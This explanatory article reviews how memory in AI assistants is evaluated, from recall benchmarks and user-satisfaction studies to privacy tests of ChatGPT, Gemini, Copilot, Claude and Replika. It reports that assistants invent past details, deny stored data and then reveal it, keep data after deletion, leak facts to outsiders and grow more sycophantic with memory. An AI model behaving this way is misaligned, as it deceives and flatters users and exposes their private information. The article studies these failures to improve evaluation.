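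The best system scored 72.5%. It stores the records as files and gives a coding agent instructions and search scripts for looking through them. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent without these additions, scored 69.3% but took about three minutes per question. The best ordinary retrieval system scored 48.5%. Without the records, the best model scored only 14.1%, so general knowledge is little help.

Wu and colleagues also gave models only the records that contain the answer, leaving out the questions with false assumptions. Codex scored 89.7%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 65.3% with the complete records and 86.3% with short excerpts and notes. For most questions, the hard part is finding the right record among hundreds and then the relevant passage within a long record. The recurring problems are an exception. Codex got only 52% of those right even with the correct records, so it had trouble using the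 evidence as well as finding it.

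## Judging what a score says about a deployed assistant

A 90% score shows that a memory system answers test questions well, but not whether the assistant's users will notice. *MemUse* tested this directly. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people kept a diary by talking to "Luke", a companion that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers paid them to write around 2,000 words a month in English about anything they liked, and the participants rated a total of 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7.

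For each session, the software picked one of seven memory conditions at random. All seven gave the model a summary of earlier conversations, at most 150 words long, and one gave it nothing else. Three added the most important 10%, the most important 50% or all of the user's past messages, with Luke's replies. The other three searched the same pools of messages and added the ten best matches.

The researchers also ran the seven set-ups on LoCoMo and two other question sets. Accuracy on these direct questions rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history, but satisfaction did not rise with it. In every condition, the average rating was within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only average, measured against each person's usual spread of ratings. The full history was rated very slightly lower than the summary, although it used 22 times as much input text.

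### One reply, three scores

To find out why, the researchers looked for moments when memory mattered. GPT-5.4 searched the transcripts for explicit signs, such as "do you remember", and people checked what it found. There were 147 such moments, or 1.4% of the users' 10,795 messages.

The paper calls this the rate at which users invoke memory, but in 66 of the 147 cases Luke recalled something unprompted, and in 8 users were reacting to being remembered. Users asked about or referred to an earlier conversation 73 times, in about 0.7% of their messages. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search would miss a user with a broken ankle who asks for weekend ideas without mentioning the injury.

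The researchers turned 72 of the 73 user-initiated moments into a benchmark. In one, Luke had earlier recommended Bruno Mars for upbeat music and four Japanese artists, including Ryuichi Sakamoto, for relaxing. The user later says they will try to relax with the music Luke recommended. With the full history in its context, GPT-4.1-mini replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and hoped that the music would bring some calm. The paper scores the moment in three ways:

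| Measure | What it tests | Music example | All moments, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct QA | whether the model answers when someone asks outright, "What upbeat artist did the system recommend?" | correct: "Bruno Mars" | 78.8% of questions |
| Reference | whether the conversational reply mentions the facts behind those questions | 0 of 4 facts | 7.9% of facts |
| Natural Integration | whether the reply shows that the model remembers the topic | no | 22.2% of replies |

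The paper's main result is the 71-point gap between the first two measures, but even a good reply could score low on Reference. The researchers' example of an ideal reply names only Sakamoto, and Luke's instructions call for one or two sentences. A user who mentions some recommended music doesn't need to hear the whole list again. Natural Integration is a fairer test, and 22.2% is still poor. Of the 72 replies, 39% were generic and 24% invented details of the earlier conversation, which is worse than forgetting it.

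However, the 22.2% depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4-nano, the judge used for the main results, accepted 25.4% of one set of GPT-4.1-mini's replies, while the larger GPT-5.4 accepted 76.1% of the same set. Human annotators disagreed almost as much at first, with one accepting 72.2% of replies and another 22.5%. A second pair, who went through worked examples first, agreed on 79% of cases. Differences between conditions scored by the same judge are therefore more reliable than any single score.

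Stronger models showed the same pattern. With only the summary, Natural Integration was 53.4% for GPT-5.5 and 32.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Adding memory raised direct-question accuracy by 32 to 34 points for each model, but Natural Integration varied by at most 8.2 points and showed no consistent trend as memory increased. In these runs the models wrote new replies to recorded moments, so users never rated those replies.

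Systems can even rank in the opposite order on direct questions and Natural Integration. With GPT-4.1-mini still writing the replies, Mem0 answered 41.5% of the direct questions, far fewer than with the full history, but its Natural Integration score was 58.3%, more than twice the full history's. Letta, another memory system, scored 61.4% on the direct questions and 56.9% on Natural Integration. A developer who chose by recall would have rejected both in favour of the full history. Perhaps a model is less likely to overlook a few extracted facts than details in months of diary entries. That can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers had a separate step list the right details for the model first, its replies still left them out in 37 of 48 cases.

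### What the flat ratings can show

The evidence that Natural Integration matters to users comes from 48 rated sessions with 16 people. Accuracy on direct questions had almost no correlation with satisfaction (0.03), while Natural Integration had a modest one (0.29). Sessions with a successful reply had ratings about 0.56 standard deviations higher. The 0.29 correlation is just within the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.046), but the association is no longer significant in a model that allows for differences between users (p = 0.08). Successful replies also weren't assigned at random, so something else, such as how clearly a person wrote that day, could have affected both the reply and the rating.

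Even if the effect is real, it would barely change the overall average, because the 48 sessions are under 4% of the 1,270 left after the researchers excluded 11 people, mostly for giving nearly the same rating every time. If a successful reply adds 0.56 standard deviations in those sessions and nothing elsewhere, going from no successes to all successes would raise that average by about 0.02. The margin of error for the difference between the two extreme conditions, with roughly 190 sessions each, is about 0.2. The average ratings were therefore bound to look flat, whether or not users cared about being remembered.

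Every condition in the study also included a summary, so nobody used a Luke with no memory. The condition changed from session to session, so nobody used a forgetful version for weeks and learned not to rely on it, or perhaps gave up on it. Of the 40 participants, 37 were women. Luke is also a diary companion, whose main job is to listen, and an assistant that books a train for the wrong week in August causes more trouble than one that forgets a playlist. The study is good evidence that people can fail to notice extra recall in a companion that already has a summary, but weak evidence about assistants that plan or act for people.

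It also gives a reason not to reward every mention of the past. Luke's unprompted recalls did not measurably increase satisfaction, and users took up the recalled topic only 30% of the time. Once Luke asked how the day had gone for the user's "little superhero", and the user replied by describing a serious fight with their wife. Eight recalls that the judge considered badly timed came in sessions rated about half a standard deviation below the person's average. Eight is a small sample, but a benchmark that counts only successful recalls would miss badly timed ones.

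*HUSH-Bench* (2026) tests a more serious version of this problem, in which an assistant brings up sensitive history that the user hasn't raised. The benchmark runs each request with and without memory. If the same remark appears in both replies, memory didn't cause it.

### Tests of products as shipped

Luke was a research system, but Wu and colleagues tested two real products, ChatGPT and Coze, in 2024. The test had to be small because the memory features worked only in the web interfaces. The histories were about a tenth as long as those in LongMemEval's shorter setting. There were only 97 questions, so ChatGPT's score of 57.7% has a margin of error of about 10 points, but chance can't explain why it scored 34 points below the same model reading the text.

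The most recent test, *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), covers more products but instead measures which personal details an assistant keeps in its stored memory. It examined the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. A program operated each website through a browser and gave each account one of two invented identities with about 83 personal attributes, from age to health and finances. The program revealed these in ordinary requests for help, without asking the assistant to remember anything. It then deleted the chat history, leaving only the stored memory, and checked which attributes remained.

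ChatGPT had stored 80.7% of the attributes, Copilot 39.8%, Gemini 33.7% and Claude 31.3%, counting an attribute as stored if it appeared in the memory page or in any answer to a direct question. When the program asked ChatGPT about one attribute at a time, only 35.0% of the responses gave the right value. Someone who asks once is likely to see accuracy closer to 35.0%.

The products also stored more than they showed users. The memory that users could inspect contained about 20% less than the researchers found using all their methods. In one case, Copilot denied having the user's birth date, then gave it in response to a more manipulative prompt. A recall benchmark would have marked the denial as forgetting.

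Jarin and colleagues treat storage as a privacy risk, whereas recall benchmarks reward it. The conflict is greatest for sensitive facts. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't store information such as health details unless the user asks, so following the policy could lower its recall score. Yet ChatGPT stored 91% of the health attributes in their test. The study also measured privacy failures that a recall score can't. All five products still disclosed some attributes 48 hours after the researchers had deleted everything. When Gemini had access to email, 31.9% of attempts to make it reveal stored facts to an outside recipient succeeded.

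These percentages are based on only two invented people, so they could differ a good deal for other users. No recent public test on the scale of LongMemEval asks several consumer products the same recall questions through their own interfaces.

### What a test through the API misses

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface other software uses to send it requests. The model then receives only what the tester supplies, while a product adds its own material.

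The biggest difference is the memory. Jarin and colleagues automated a browser because the companies' APIs don't include the products' long-term memory. A test of an OpenAI model with Mem0 is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT, which uses different software to select what to store and retrieve. Results from one account may not apply to another either, because users can turn memory off.

The instructions differ as well. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt that the company updates periodically, and these updates don't apply to the API. Such instructions can affect how a model uses its memory. In *MemUse*, prompts that told the model to look for references to the past and mention specific details raised Natural Integration without changing what it had stored.

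The model that replies may not even be the one the user chose. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models. An API test of the original model would never trigger this redirection.

Products also change between tests. Meta AI and Perplexity both dropped their long-term memory features while Jarin and colleagues were preparing their study, so the researchers had to leave them out. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company withdrew the update and began revising its training methods and system prompts. A score measured in the week of the release would soon have been out of date.

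API tests are still useful because they let a researcher fix the model version, change one component and run the test again, which a consumer website rarely allows. But it is a mistake to present the result as a finding about the product. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of long-term mental health support, avoids this by stating that its memory software is not a validated equivalent of any consumer assistant. The study ran one simulated person through 30 sessions with two combinations of model and memory. Both stored a similar number of memories, but one made 56 recommendations and the other 13. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can't show whether the model or the memory caused the difference.

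### Guesses that become facts

Recall questions are about things the user said. A memory that contains all those things plus fifty false guesses about the user can still get full marks, as long as no question is about the guesses.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how readily models guess. They gave 12 models three facts about an invented person, such as their job and a hobby, and set six tasks that included choosing a birthday gift and describing the person's apartment. A judge model sorted each claim about the person into one of four classes: grounded in the facts, a reasonable one-step inference, a stereotype, or a fabrication. The main measure is

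over-inference rate = (stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) / all claims.

The rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. Asking the models to check their own claims was a poor safeguard, since Qwen3-8B classed only 13% of its claims as unsupported.

The tasks explain part of the result. Describing a stranger's apartment from three facts requires making things up, and over-inference ranged from 27% on the most concrete task to 59% on the most imaginative. The guesses do lasting harm only if the assistant stores them. In a small follow-up with eight rounds of conversation, 9 of the 12 models steadily added inferred attributes to a stored profile, typically 5 to 15 per round. But the follow-up used only two invented people, and its prompt told the models to keep earlier attributes.

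Memories from real use look better. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries from the ChatGPT memories of people who had requested and donated their own data, and found that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. About 330 entries were not, and a recall test would probably miss most of them.

Dash and colleagues also found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions, and 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it. An accurate, easily retrieved entry may still be one the user never wanted the assistant to keep.

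A less obvious error is to record the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. Suppose the assistant proposes that the garden user take the last week of August off, and she changes the subject. The memory is wrong if it then records "taking the last week of August off". *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) looked for this error in two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Among the stored proposals that users had never acknowledged, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information. OpenJarvis also kept the limits on a proposal, such as "only for this trip", in only 4–11% of the cases where they applied. A benchmark could test for these errors by asking questions such as "Did I agree to take that week off?"

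### Agreement that grows with memory

A developer might prefer to measure user satisfaction if recall scores miss so much. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemoryCD* for tests that reflect it. They note that consumer companies often favour A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Their benchmark uses years of real Amazon reviews instead of invented users, and tests whether a model can predict how a person will rate or describe a product. A high score wouldn't show that the model satisfies its users, and satisfying them isn't always good.

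The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how good test results can miss a problem. In an account quoted by the developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said that most of its offline evaluations looked good and that A/B tests seemed to show that users liked the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* adds that memory sometimes made the problem worse, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

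Stronger evidence about memory has come since. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. They counted the questions that a model had answered correctly without any history, and measured how often it switched to the wrong answer that the user's belief supported. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

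| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| the conversation itself | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The likely cause is that a memory system keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake after criticism. Bensal and colleagues then changed one memory system to include the assistant's messages or to store a summary of the conversation. Both changes reduced sycophancy without reducing factual recall. Two systems with the same recall score can therefore differ greatly in how often they reinforce a user's errors.

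The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use than in the test. Mem0 returned an average of 1.3 memories per moral question, so the mistaken belief was almost all the information the model had about the user. A single belief would carry less weight in a memory with hundreds of entries.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 students asked their everyday questions to a chatbot set up for the study. The researchers then gave five models each student's history, or a memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on personal conflicts. With the profiles, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

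The effect therefore isn't inevitable, but GPT-5.1's result doesn't show that newer models are unaffected, since GPT-5.2 was strongly affected in the other study. One study counts wrong answers to questions with an agreed answer, and the other counts advice that avoids telling users they were at fault, so an evaluator should run both kinds of test, each with and without memory.

### Safeguards in long conversations

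Long conversations can also weaken a model's safety training. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. It said ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but might eventually give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages. A recall benchmark wouldn't detect this, because the model may remember everything the user said and still respond badly.

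Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The company warns that error rates on its difficult test sets don't represent ordinary use. The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails with real users, though comparing scores could show whether one version is safer than another on the same conversations.

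Multi-session use adds a harder case, in which one conversation may contain signs of distress and a later one a request that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" for such cases, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and separately from ordinary memory. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases about harming others.

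OpenAI reports these gains without the starting scores, so an improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%. It also rated the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. The company calls recognizing risks that emerge over time a long-term challenge. All of these figures come from its internal tests, and an outside researcher using the API would be testing a system without the summaries.

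### Claims and the evidence they need

The last column gives the closest existing evidence, which in several rows falls well short of what the claim needs.

| Claim about an assistant | Evidence it needs | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "It can find facts in months of conversation." | questions on histories of that length, with no-memory and evidence-only runs for comparison | LongMemEval and BEAM |
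| "The product remembers what users tell it." | sessions and questions entered through the product itself, with the date, plan and settings on record, and a repeat after each major update | Wu and colleagues for recall in 2024; Jarin and colleagues for storage in 2026 |
| "It uses what it remembers in conversation." | replies to natural messages, scored by a judge that agrees with trained people | *MemUse* |
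| "Better memory makes users more satisfied." | people randomly assigned to one memory system for months, including a group with none, with ratings and a record of who stops using it | *MemUse*, which changed the memory every session |
| "It knows when to leave the past alone." | the same requests with and without memory, including some for which sensitive history is irrelevant | *HUSH-Bench* |
| "What it stores about users is true." | a check of every stored entry against the conversations, including guesses and suggestions the user never accepted | Dash and colleagues; *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* |
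| "Memory doesn't make it flatter users." | the same questions with no history, the full history and stored memories, on both facts and personal advice | Bensal and colleagues; Jain and colleagues |
| "Its safeguards hold over months of use." | outside tests of the live product with warning signs spread over many sessions, reported as absolute failure rates | internal tests by OpenAI |
| "Deleted information is gone." | direct and indirect questions after deletion and a waiting period | Jarin and colleagues |
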